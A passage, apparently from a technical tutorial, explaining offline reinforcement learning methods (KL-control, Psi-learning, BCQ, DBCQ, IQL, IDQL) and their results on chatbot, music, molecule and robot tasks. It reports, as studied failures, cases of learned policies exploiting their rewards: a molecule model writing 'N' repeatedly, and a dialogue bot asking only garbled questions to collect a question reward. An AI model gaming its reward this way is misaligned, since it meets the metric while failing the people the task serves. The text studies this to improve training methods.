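In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, the network learned to earn reward by writing "N" over and over or a long row of carbon atoms, and the authors had to add penalties for both. A prior gives little protection against long rows of carbon, because it already assigns carbon a high probability. With these penalties, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

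The melody network learned online. It wrote new melodies during training and a program scored them against the rules, so if the network overestimated a note's value, the scores could correct the estimate. The prior was needed because the reward was incomplete. In the dialogue work, the prior also had to limit extrapolation error.

### From a penalty on replies to a penalty on tokens

KL-control starts from complete trajectories. Let $\xi$ be a trajectory, $q(\xi)$ its probability when the learned policy $\pi$ chooses the words, and $p(\xi)$ its probability when the prior chooses them. The objective is

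$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\xi)]/c - D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over trajectories from the learned policy:

$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(\xi) - \log p(\xi)]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the prior is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to text that is unlikely under the prior.

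A trajectory's probability is a product of one factor for each word the bot chooses and one for each reply from the human. The human's replies depend only on the conversation so far, so those factors are the same in $q(\xi)$ and $p(\xi)$ and cancel in the ratio. Only the bot's own choices remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \Big[ r_t/c + \log p(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \Big]$$

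The KL penalty on a whole conversation splits into two adjustments to the reward for each token. The $\log p$ term penalizes improbable words, by about 2.3 for a word with a prior probability of 0.1 and 6.9 for one at 0.001. The $-\log \pi$ term rewards the policy for spreading probability over several tokens. Without it, the best policy always picks the same token in a given state, which produces poor dialogue or music, and dialogue models already tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

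For a single choice with no later consequences, the policy that maximises this sum is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto p(a|s)\, e^{r(s,a)/c}$$

Suppose the prior opens a reply to a complaint with an apology 90% of the time and with a question 10% of the time. The question earns a reward of 1 and the apology earns 0. With $c = 2$, the value used in the dialogue experiments, the policy asks the question 15% of the time. With $c = 0.5$, the value used for the published melodies, it asks 45% of the time. The policy never chooses a word with zero prior probability, but any other word can become the most likely choice if its estimated reward is high enough. BCQ's filter, by contrast, excludes words regardless of their estimated reward.

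### The soft backup

The two log terms must also enter the Bellman backup, since a word now may lead to improbable words later. Let $\Psi(s,a)$ be a Q-value that includes them:

$$\Psi(s,a) = r/c + \log p(a|s) + \gamma V(s')$$

The value of a state then averages over the policy's choices and adds the bonus for the current one:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[\Psi(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

The policy that makes $V(s)$ as large as possible is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

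$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{\Psi(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\Psi(s,b)}}$$

Taking the logarithm of this policy gives $\log \pi^*(a|s) = \Psi(s,a) - \log \sum_b e^{\Psi(s,b)}$. The bracket in the formula for $V(s)$ therefore has the same value for every action, and that value is $V(s)$ itself:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{\Psi(s,b)}$$

Putting this into the definition of $\Psi$ gives the training target:

$$y = r/c + \log p(a|s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$$

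Konrad Rawlik and colleagues introduced the method, called Ψ-learning, in 2012. Their version updated the prior during training and penalised each new policy for departing from the previous one. Jaques and colleagues fixed the prior to a trained sequence model. Their dialogue experiments also included a simpler variant, KL-control Q, which adds the log terms to the reward but keeps the ordinary maximum in the target. Snell and colleagues later used the dialogue version of Ψ-learning as a baseline.

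Jaques and colleagues argue that Ψ-learning overestimates less because it avoids a hard maximum over noisy values. This looks wrong at first, since the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest value in the sum. The answer is in the $\log p$ term. If $\Psi(s,a) = \log p(a|s) + G(s,a)$, the last part of the target becomes

$$\gamma \log \sum_{a'} p(a'|s')\, e^{G(s',a')}$$

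This is a soft average of $G$ under the prior, and it lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum. If 20,000 words are equally likely and equally good, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.1 in $G$, the soft average is too high by about 0.005 and the hard maximum by about 0.4. With a realistic prior, an error on a very unlikely word has even less effect unless the error is huge.

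That calculation assumes that the network's values contain $\log p$ for every word, which the training target does not guarantee because it includes $\log p(a|s)$ only for the recorded token $a$. If no bot in the log used a word in a given state, no target lowers that word's value there for being improbable. The Q-network starts from a language model's weights, so its first estimates for unrecorded words follow the prior, but training on other words can shift them.

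A third method in *Sequence Tutor*, G-learning, avoids this gap. Its network learns only $G$, and the policy multiplies $e^G$ by the prior's probability at each step. On melodies, it stayed closest to the prior but followed the rules worst, with 28.7% of its notes out of key against 0.6% for Ψ-learning. It also inherited some of the original network's tendency to repeat notes. In the dialogue studies, people rated only the Q and Ψ versions of KL-control, so there is no direct evidence on whether G-learning's more explicit constraint would have helped with language.

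### Pessimistic targets and a short horizon

BCQ leans towards the lower of two Q-networks' estimates. Jaques and colleagues got several estimates from one network by using dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, to prevent overfitting. Here the target network runs $M$ times on the same input with different units switched off, and the lowest output counts:

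$$Q(s',a') = \min_{i=1,\dots,M} Q(s',a';\, d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th random selection. If five passes value a word at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.9, the target uses 0.5. Outputs should vary more for words the network knows little about, so the minimum penalises those words most.

The 2020 paper uses $M = 5$. The lowest of five normally distributed outputs lies, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations below their mean. This offsets only part of the excess of about 4 standard deviations calculated earlier for 20,000 words, and only if the spread between passes reflects the real error. The evidence from human ratings is weak. Adding dropout targets to plain Q-learning slightly lowered its total rating in one set of ratings and slightly raised it in the other, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

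The backup runs through the human's reply, so the bot can learn to say things that lead to a better next turn. However, the 2020 paper lists a discount of 0.5, and its equations apply the discount at every token. If the reward for a ten-word utterance arrives with the last word, the first word receives $0.5^9$ of it, or about 0.2%, and an even smaller fraction of any reward from the bot's next turn. With the discount of 0.99 that Snell and colleagues later used, the first word would receive 91% of the utterance's reward. The effect is milder if each word gets its own share of the reward, but a discount of 0.5 still leaves little of the long-range planning that motivates reinforcement learning for conversation.

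### How DBCQ chooses a word

In state $s$, DBCQ samples $n$ tokens from the prior, scores each with the Q-network, and picks the best:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i \sim p(\cdot|s)} Q(s,a_i)$$

DBCQ has no perturbation network because words are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly. To make the comparison fair, DBCQ uses the same language model and dropout targets as KL-control. Scott Fujimoto, the lead author of BCQ, approved the algorithm.

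Jaques and colleagues describe the original BCQ as sampling from its model both in training and in use, but they don't specify whether the maximum in DBCQ's training target also ranged over sampled words. If it ranged over the whole vocabulary, DBCQ trained exactly the same Q-network as plain Q-learning with dropout targets and used the prior only to filter the result.

### A log from more than 40 chatbots

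Jaques and colleagues collected their data by letting people chat online with over 40 dialogue models, which they had trained on film dialogue or casual Reddit conversations. The models differed in architecture and extra training objectives. The 2019 log contained 14,232 pairs of a user's input and a bot's response, fewer than the number of words in the vocabulary.

Several models produced this log, so the behaviour policy was a mixture of them. The prior was a single pretrained model, and the Q-networks started from the best model trained on Reddit. The prior could therefore propose a word that no bot in the log had used in a comparable state. Fujimoto and colleagues had reduced this risk by fitting BCQ's model to the batch.

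Model averaging, which Fujimoto suggested, can narrow the gap between the prior and a log that many models produced by combining the predictions of several pretrained models into one prior. If one model gives "refund" a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.02, an equal average is 0.11. The weights can also favour models that did well in conversation. The averaged prior still isn't the behaviour policy, because a bot's earlier words make some of the models much more likely than others to have produced its next word.

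The rewards came from cues in the text rather than explicit ratings. A sentiment detector scored the user's reply, and a program counted signs of laughter such as "ha" and "lol". Other rewards went to long conversations, long user replies, and questions from the bot. A response got 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

Plain Q-learning on this log, called Batch Q in the paper, learned to exploit the question reward. It asked only questions and used the maximum number of tokens in every sentence. When the user wrote "what's up?", it replied with fragments about how exciting something sounded and whether the user wanted to talk. When the user agreed to talk, it asked "where did you say to me?" and continued in the same way.

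The two faults here have different causes. The garbled phrases don't occur in the log, and the authors attribute them to overestimated values for unfamiliar text. But questions do earn the reward, so even a perfect Q-network would have learned to ask them constantly. BCQ's theory addresses only the first fault. A prior can restrain both, because constant questions are also improbable under it.

### The 2019 ratings

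In 2019, 90 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. They could also vote individual responses up or down. The table gives the ratings from the appendix of the 2020 paper, with 95% confidence intervals for the totals. The last two columns are in standard deviations from the average, and "elicited reward" measures how positively people responded.

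| Model | Fluency | Diversity | Total | Votes | Elicited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, without RL | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| KL-control Ψ | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| KL-control Q | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 ± 1.58 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Batch Q with dropout targets | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 ± 1.82 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
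| DBCQ | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 ± 1.55 | −0.23 | −0.02 |

Both KL-control bots scored higher than every other bot trained on the log. Their lead over DBCQ is fairly secure, but the intervals for KL-control and Batch Q overlap, and the two KL-control variants are too close to rank. DBCQ's last place is uncertain because its interval overlaps those of both Batch Q versions.

The largest gap is between the prior, the language model that had received no reinforcement learning (RL), and everything below it. The prior scored almost four points above the best RL bot. In 2019 the authors acknowledged this only in a footnote, where they wrote that RL had improved the elicited reward over the prior but not the quality ratings. The reward improved by only 0.08 standard deviations for Ψ-learning. Batch Q with dropout targets achieved the same elicited reward, 0.03, but people rated its conversation far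 lower, so the reward was a poor guide to what people liked.

### Why DBCQ did badly

DBCQ had the lowest fluency of any bot, even though every word it wrote came from its prior, the most fluent bot. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the separation between the Q-network and the prior. They found that, without a penalty, the RL policies diverged from the prior quickly and continuously during training. In their explanation, the Q-network then gives unrealistic values to the words the prior proposes, and so picks bad ones. They call the resulting text "highly 'diverse' (random)", which fits DBCQ's low fluency and relatively high diversity. They add that BCQ's perturbation network, which DBCQ lacks, may be critical to BCQ's performance.

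The missing perturbation network is probably not the cause, because the Atari version of BCQ also lacks it and beat its rivals. The first explanation is more plausible, and sampling makes the problem worse. Suppose the prior gives one word a probability of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 over thousands of rare words. DBCQ draws ten candidates, and typically eight are copies of the common word. The copies all have the same Q-value, so they don't raise the word's chance of being chosen. If the Q-values are pure noise, each distinct candidate is equally likely to have the highest one, and the common word is chosen only about 42% of the time. A useless Q-network therefore makes DBCQ worse than its prior, because it flattens the prior's distribution and selects rare words far too often at every position in the sentence.

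The comparison is also an imperfect test of BCQ, because the candidates came from a prior that was not fitted to the log, the training target may not have enforced the constraint, and DBCQ had no threshold to exclude rare words.

The 2020 paper includes a test in which the model of likely actions did come from the batch. The test used two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with $p(a|s)$ fitted to the recorded steps and each method run 50 times. On the pole task, DBCQ matched or beat both imitation and plain Q-learning in all four kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, where plain Q-learning failed to learn. KL-control beat all three. DBCQ did worse when the data were noisy, which the setup made almost certain. It drew two candidates from two possible actions, so if the model gave both actions equal probability, both draws would be the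 worse action a quarter of the time. If noisy data raised the worse action's probability to 70%, this would happen in 49% of steps. KL-control could still choose the better action by accepting the penalty.

### What more data changed

For the 2020 study, the log had grown to 46,061 pairs. The researchers removed one-character responses, profanity and invalid inputs, which left 45,179. They also changed how they chose rewards. They computed 30 candidate cues and kept only those that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. This excluded conversation length, which earlier work had treated as a sign of engagement. The eight remaining cues covered the user's sentiment and laughter, the similarity between the bot's words and the user's, and the bot's sentiment, questions and avoidance of repetition.

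Eighty new workers gave 600 ratings, after at least six turns with each bot. The prior this time was a plainer model with 76.6 million parameters, without the earlier prior's extra training on sentiment and meaning. The prior again scored highest, with a total of 16.03. KL-control Q scored 12.18 and KL-control Ψ 11.30, followed by DBCQ at 10.17, Batch Q with dropout targets at 9.38 and plain Batch Q at 8.70. As a group, the KL-control bots scored significantly higher than DBCQ and the Batch Q bots. Individually, however, DBCQ's interval this time overlapped with those of both KL-control variants, and DBCQ now scored higher than Batch Q. Across the two studies, KL-control's advantage over unconstrained Q-learning was more consistent than its advantage over DBCQ.

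KL-control with Ψ-learning also raised the elicited reward, from −0.04 for the prior to 0.25, a much larger gain than in 2019. People laughed more and replied more positively, but they rated the conversations lower and gave fewer upvotes. The biggest drop was in diversity, from 4.05 for the prior to 2.30. Jaques and colleagues found more repetition in the RL bots, both within utterances and across conversations, and suspect that the bots relied on the narrow range of exchanges that had earned high rewards because the log was small. The entropy bonus in the objective was supposed to counteract this but evidently wasn't strong enough.

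Because training was offline, the researchers could try other goals on the same log. Each run took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card, so they trained eight more bots with Ψ-learning, one for each of seven kinds of cue and one for the manual votes. All eight scored higher than the bot trained on the full combination, with totals from 12.05 to 15.48. However, the bot trained on votes received slightly fewer upvotes than average, at −0.05, which the researchers attribute to how rarely people voted.

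The bot that had learned to avoid repetition scored 15.48 in total, which is statistically indistinguishable from the prior's 16.03. Repetition was more common in the RL bots than in the model they started from, and even with a reward targeting it, this bot's diversity rating reached only 2.95. The paper concedes that its rewards were insufficient to improve conversation quality with the available data. It recommends the method mainly for giving a bot specific traits, such as politeness, when a developer is willing to accept lower ratings.

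## Implicit Q-learning

BCQ and KL-control both use a second model to limit unfamiliar actions. Kostrikov and colleagues designed implicit Q-learning (IQL) to train without such a model. During training, IQL evaluates the Q-network only on state-action pairs in the dataset.

### From the average action to the best one

IQL starts from the loss behind single-step RL. Researchers call it SARSA-style, after the five items it uses (state, action, reward, next state, next action):

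$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(r + \gamma \bar{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\bar{Q}$ is the slowly changing copy of the Q-network. The target uses only recorded actions, but squared error is smallest at the mean of the targets, so the network learns the value of the behaviour policy. To improve the policy repeatedly, the target should use the value of the best action in the support, which BCQ approximates with its model of the data. IQL instead changes the loss so that regression on the recorded actions estimates a value close to the highest among them.

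### The expectile loss

Let $u$ be the target minus the estimate. The expectile loss is an asymmetric squared error:

$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\, u^2$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when the estimate is above the target and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low has loss $\tau u^2$, and one that is too high has loss $(1-\tau) u^2$. The $\tau$-expectile is the value that minimises the average loss. With $\tau = 0.5$, the two errors count equally and the expectile is the mean. A larger $\tau$ raises the expectile.

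Suppose the recorded action in some state is worth 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. An estimate $m$ has an average loss of $p\tau(1-m)^2 + (1-p)(1-\tau)m^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

The table shows this for a good action that makes up 10% of the data. The last column gives the expectile for the shop's two opening replies, which are equally common and worth 0.8 and 0.4.

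| $\tau$ | Good action worth 1, in 10% of the data | Replies worth 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

In the first example, the loss multiplies the odds of the good action by $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. An action with odds of 1 to 9 then gets half the total weight. A rarer action needs a larger $\tau$ to have the same influence, which is a problem when the actions are words.

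This dependence on frequency also has an advantage. Under tabular batch-constrained Q-learning, one successful joke by one clerk was enough to give its state a value of 1. If the other 299 recorded openings are worth 0.8, the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is only 0.806, because one record in 300 has little influence even when it is weighted nine times as heavily as each of the others.

Quantiles can also capture the upper end of the values. In the 10% example, however, a quantile stays at 0 until $\tau$ reaches 0.9 and then jumps to 1, while the expectile rises smoothly. Kostrikov and colleagues found that expectiles worked somewhat better than quantiles. In an ablation of *QHyer* (2026), a method for robots that must reach a given goal, expectile regression scored best and varied least between runs, followed by quantile regression and then the ordinary mean.

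### Lucky transitions

Applying the expectile loss directly to the SARSA-style targets fails when state transitions are random, because a target can be high either because the next action was good or because the environment happened to move to a good state.

Suppose a clerk can send a plain reply that always leads to a position worth 0.6, or a joke that delights 30% of customers (worth 1) and puts off the rest (worth 0). The joke's true value is 0.3. At $\tau = 0.9$, the expectile of its targets is $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or about 0.79, so the learner ranks the joke above the plain reply. This is a mistake because the clerk can't choose how the customer reacts. The U-shaped maze had the same kind of randomness, since each move had a 25% chance of sending the agent to a random state.

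Kostrikov and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by training a second network for the state value $V$. It takes the expectile over recorded actions only:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_2^\tau(\bar{Q}(s,a) - V(s))\big]$$

The Q-network then learns from $V$ with ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

The squared error averages over the customers' reactions, so the joke gets its true value of 0.3. The expectile is then applied over the actions, which are the joke and the plain reply. This removes the optimism about random outcomes, but it can't make up for outcomes missing from the log. If the log contains only one joke and the customer laughed, the joke's estimated value is still 1.

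### The full algorithm

Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-networks and use the lower of their estimates for $V$ and for the policy. Each round of training takes a batch of recorded steps and does the following:

1. Update $V(s)$ with the expectile loss, using the slowly changing copies of the Q-networks.
2. Update both Q-networks towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.
3. Move the slow copies 0.5% of the way towards the current Q-networks.

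These steps produce values but no rule for acting. For policy extraction, IQL uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an existing method that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. It trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ every recorded action has the same weight, so the method reduces to behavioural cloning. As $\beta$ grows, the actions with the highest values dominate. Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100 to keep a few steps from outweighing the rest.

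With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy and no cap, the solution is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

This has the same form as the KL-control policy for a single choice, with the behaviour policy as the prior and $\beta$ in place of $1/c$. So IQL still applies a KL constraint, but only when it extracts the policy. Of the shop's two replies, the policy produces the question 77% of the time at $\beta = 3$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$. The policy doesn't affect the values, so developers can train it alongside them or afterwards.

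Some later methods avoid training a separate Q-network by learning only $V$ and using $V(s') - V(s)$ as the advantage. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses such a variant and notes that it is biased when outcomes are random, since it credits the action for whichever state happened to follow. This reintroduces the bias toward lucky transitions during policy extraction.

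### What the theorems guarantee

The analysis by Kostrikov and colleagues assumes that both regressions reach their exact solutions, with the true behaviour policy and the true transition probabilities. If $\mathbb{E}^\tau$ is the $\tau$-expectile, these solutions satisfy

$$V_\tau(s) = \mathbb{E}^\tau_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q_\tau(s,a)], \qquad Q_\tau(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_\tau(s')]$$

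The values never fall as $\tau$ rises. If $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, then $V_{\tau_1}(s) \le V_{\tau_2}(s)$ in every state. The proof replaces $\tau_1$ with $\tau_2$ one time step after another, and each replacement leaves the value the same or raises it. The values also have a ceiling:

$$V_\tau(s) \le \max_{a \,:\, \pi_\beta(a|s)>0} Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-value for a policy that only uses actions in the support. An expectile is a weighted average of the Q-values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Finally, as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_\tau(s)$ converges to this ceiling. The result rests on a lemma that the expectiles of a bounded random variable approach the top of its range.

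IQL therefore covers a spectrum from single-step RL at $\tau = 0.5$ to Q-learning within the support as $\tau$ approaches 1. At practical settings it can be far from Q-learning, because every backup falls short of the maximum and the shortfalls multiply. Suppose a path has ten junctions, and at each one half of the recorded moves continue towards a reward of 1 while the other half end the run with no reward. Ignoring the discount, the best policy is worth 1 from the start. The expectile multiplies the value by $\tau$ at each junction, so IQL's estimate at the start is $\tau^{10}$, which is about 0.001 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.03 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.35 at $\tau = 0.9$. The right move still has the higher value at every setting, but at $\tau = 0.5$ the difference at the first junction is only about 0.002, and a small error in the network can hide it.

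A very large $\tau$ causes the opposite problem when the Q-values contain errors. If many actions are equally good and have the same independent errors as in the earlier calculation for the maximum, the expectile is too high by about 0.34 standard deviations at $\tau = 0.7$, 0.86 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 1.72 at $\tau = 0.99$. These figures don't grow with the number of actions, whereas the maximum over 20,000 words was too high by about 4.0. Still, backups can pass the overestimate to earlier states, and taking the lower of two Q-networks offsets only some of it. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a larger $\tau$ also makes the optimisation harder, so they tune it.

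### Locomotion and AntMaze

On D4RL, Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for all locomotion tasks, and $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$ for all AntMaze tasks. The table gives their total scores over nine locomotion datasets and six mazes. For each locomotion dataset, a score of 100 is about expert level. For each maze, it means the ant reached the goal on every attempt. Among the methods compared, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and TD3+BC trains an actor to choose actions with high Q-values, with a cloning term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.

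| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Cloning, best 10% of trajectories | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| Single-step RL | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The locomotion results provide little evidence about IQL's value estimates, because many of these datasets contain near-optimal runs that a learner can copy. Cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories already scores 666.2, so most of the improvement over plain cloning comes from ignoring bad runs.

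AntMaze is the better test because it requires stitching. IQL's lead over CQL is largest in the two biggest mazes, where it scored 39.6 and 47.5 against 15.8 and 14.9. CQL scored higher only in one of the two small mazes, by 84.0 to 62.2. Raising $\tau$ improved the AntMaze scores, as expected from the ten-junction example. IQL also trained in about 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL.

The margin over CQL is probably larger than the table shows. When Kostrikov and colleagues ran CQL themselves as a starting point for further online training, it scored 151.5 on the same six mazes. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports only 89.0 for CQL, despite a careful search over settings, while its IQL score of 384.0 matches the original result.

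### How sensitive the results are

That re-benchmark also changed IQL's implementation choices one at a time on the locomotion tasks. The official configuration was already the best, and several plausible alternatives cost over 100 points:

| Change to the official configuration | Fall in total score |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate for the policy | 14.4% |
| Higher $\tau$ | 16.2% |
| Training the policy after the values instead of alongside them | 16.3% |
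| No reward normalisation | 17.2% |

Reward normalisation matters partly because it changes the effective $\beta$. The official code rescales rewards so that the returns in each dataset span 1,000 points. If the original returns span 4,000, every advantage is four times as large without this rescaling, which has the same effect on the AWR weights as raising $\beta$ from 3 to 12.

The effect of training order is harder to explain, because the policy never influences the values and training it later should not change them. A policy trained alongside the values learns from many successive versions of the Q-networks. This averaging may protect it from errors in the final version, but the ablation does not test this.

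In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) reran IQL with one group of settings per domain and got 368.4 on AntMaze but only 629.5 on locomotion. Over 50 of the points lost on locomotion came from one dataset for the hopping robot, where the score fell from 94.7 in the original paper to 42.5. The re-benchmark scored 94.2 on that dataset. The original paper also used the same settings for all locomotion tasks, so a lack of per-task tuning can't explain the drop.

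Despite this fragility, IQL had the best overall performance across two collections of datasets in the re-benchmark. One of these, RL Unplugged, consists of samples from the training histories of online agents, which include many different policies. IQL scored 3,076.9 there, close to the 3,089.7 of an ordinary off-policy method with no constraint and well above the 2,038.4 of single-step RL. But with carefully chosen implementation details, CQL and another older method outperformed IQL on D4RL's locomotion tasks.

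### The policy behind the values

A state value is an average over some policy's choices, but IQL computes $V$ without naming a policy. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues worked out which one it belongs to. They proved that $V$ is the ordinary mean of the Q-values under an implicit policy

$$\pi_{\text{imp}}(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\, |\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))|$$

The implicit policy comes from multiplying the probabilities of actions with Q-values above $V$ by $\tau$ and those of actions with Q-values below $V$ by $1-\tau$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example where 10% of actions are worth 1 and $\tau = 0.9$, this policy picks one of these actions half the time, which is why $V$ is 0.5.

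In the same state, the policy extracted with AWR picks a good action 69% of the time at $\beta = 3$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 10$. The values that guide the policy are therefore based on worse later choices than it will actually make.

Replacing the expectile with an exponential loss would remove the mismatch. It gives

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\, e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

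where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$ in AWR. This is the soft average that appears in KL-control, again with the behaviour policy as the prior, and it matches the AWR policy exactly. In the D4RL experiments, however, the exponential loss was unstable and scored worse than the expectile. The theoretically consistent choice was not the best in practice. More recent robotics work has kept the asymmetric backup while changing the statistic. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains general-purpose robot policies on data from a fleet, learns a whole distribution of values and takes a quantile of it.

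Hansen-Estruch and colleagues thought the shape of the extracted policy was a more serious problem. IQL's standard policy for robots is a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If some recorded robots passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a Gaussian fitted to both can peak in the middle and steer the robot into the obstacle. A softmax over tokens can put high probability on several unrelated words, so language models don't have this limitation.

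Implicit diffusion Q-learning (IDQL) instead fits a diffusion model to the recorded actions. The model turns random noise into an action through many small corrections, and it can represent a distribution with several peaks. When the robot acts, IDQL samples candidate actions from the model and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The totals rose to 739.2 on locomotion and 474.6 on AntMaze. Sampling from the implicit policy did worse, probably because it still sometimes produces poor actions.

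Taking the best of several samples is close to BCQ's rule for acting, and it is also vulnerable to extrapolation error. With a simpler network for the diffusion model, performance fell as the number of candidates grew, especially in AntMaze. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues observed that such networks generate outliers, whose values the Q-network may overestimate. IQL keeps unseen actions out of training, but extrapolation error can still affect the choice of action if the extraction step scores unseen actions.

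### Extraction as the bottleneck

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests how much performance depends on policy extraction. The researchers trained values with IQL and two methods that estimate the behaviour policy's value, then extracted policies from the same values in different ways. They varied the amount of data for each stage separately, using 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

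The main comparison was between AWR and DDPG+BC, which trains an actor with a behavior-cloning term, as TD3+BC does. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker, with IQL values and data from exploratory policies, DDPG+BC scored 191, AWR scored 99, and choosing the best of several sampled actions scored 140.

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, AWR can only blend recorded actions, so it can't use the Q-values to reach a better action just beyond them. Second, it wastes data when $\beta$ is large. A step with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$, so a few steps dominate and the policy overfits. Third, every weight is positive, so AWR never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. A flexible network that sees each state only once can raise the probability of every recorded action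 and end up close to plain cloning.

The values still matter where rewards are sparse and the data is poor. In a large AntMaze, policies extracted by three different methods scored between 12 and 24 with IQL's values, and all scored 0 with single-step values.

Park and colleagues also found a problem that better extraction on the recorded states doesn't solve. They continued training IQL agents online in six D4RL tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the error fell only on states that the agent itself visited and stayed flat on states from the dataset. This suggests that the offline policy had already learned what it could about familiar states and failed mostly in unfamiliar ones. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating the policy at regular intervals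 while it acts. Each update takes a few training steps on recorded runs that start near the current state and look promising for the current goal. The method improved goal-conditioned IQL, and larger networks using the same amount of compute did not match its gains.

Developers of large robot policies have also looked for replacements for AWR. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains on all the data with ordinary supervised learning and adds an input indicating whether each action had a high advantage. At run time, this input is set to high advantage. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) warns that conditioning on a fixed high advantage can itself take a policy outside its training distribution. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weighted imitation but first replaces each recorded action with a better one nearby.

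*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to IQL. Lin and colleagues trained a policy by cloning alone, froze it, and let a separately trained critic choose among its proposals. With an IQL critic, the method raised average success from 47.89% to 68.49% on 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks. With a plain Q-learning critic, it beat standard IQL in most of the six environments. They argue that the expectile makes IQL's values too cautious, and that the critic needs less protection against unfamiliar actions when a cloned policy supplies the candidates. The number of candidates then becomes the setting to tune, because a larger number also gives the critic more chances to pick an overrated action.

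This kind of reranking is easier to adopt for language than DDPG+BC, which needs the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action. Tokens are discrete, so this gradient is undefined, but a language model can still propose tokens for a critic to rank.

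## Implicit language Q-learning: training and decoding

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) generates text with a language model cloned from the log and uses a critic's values to shift that model's probabilities at each token. Snell and colleagues released it in 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023. ILQL keeps IQL's expectile backup but trains no new policy. The critic has to score the whole vocabulary at each position, including tokens that never appear there in the log, so ILQL adds a training penalty that lowers the values of those tokens.

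### From a log to two language models

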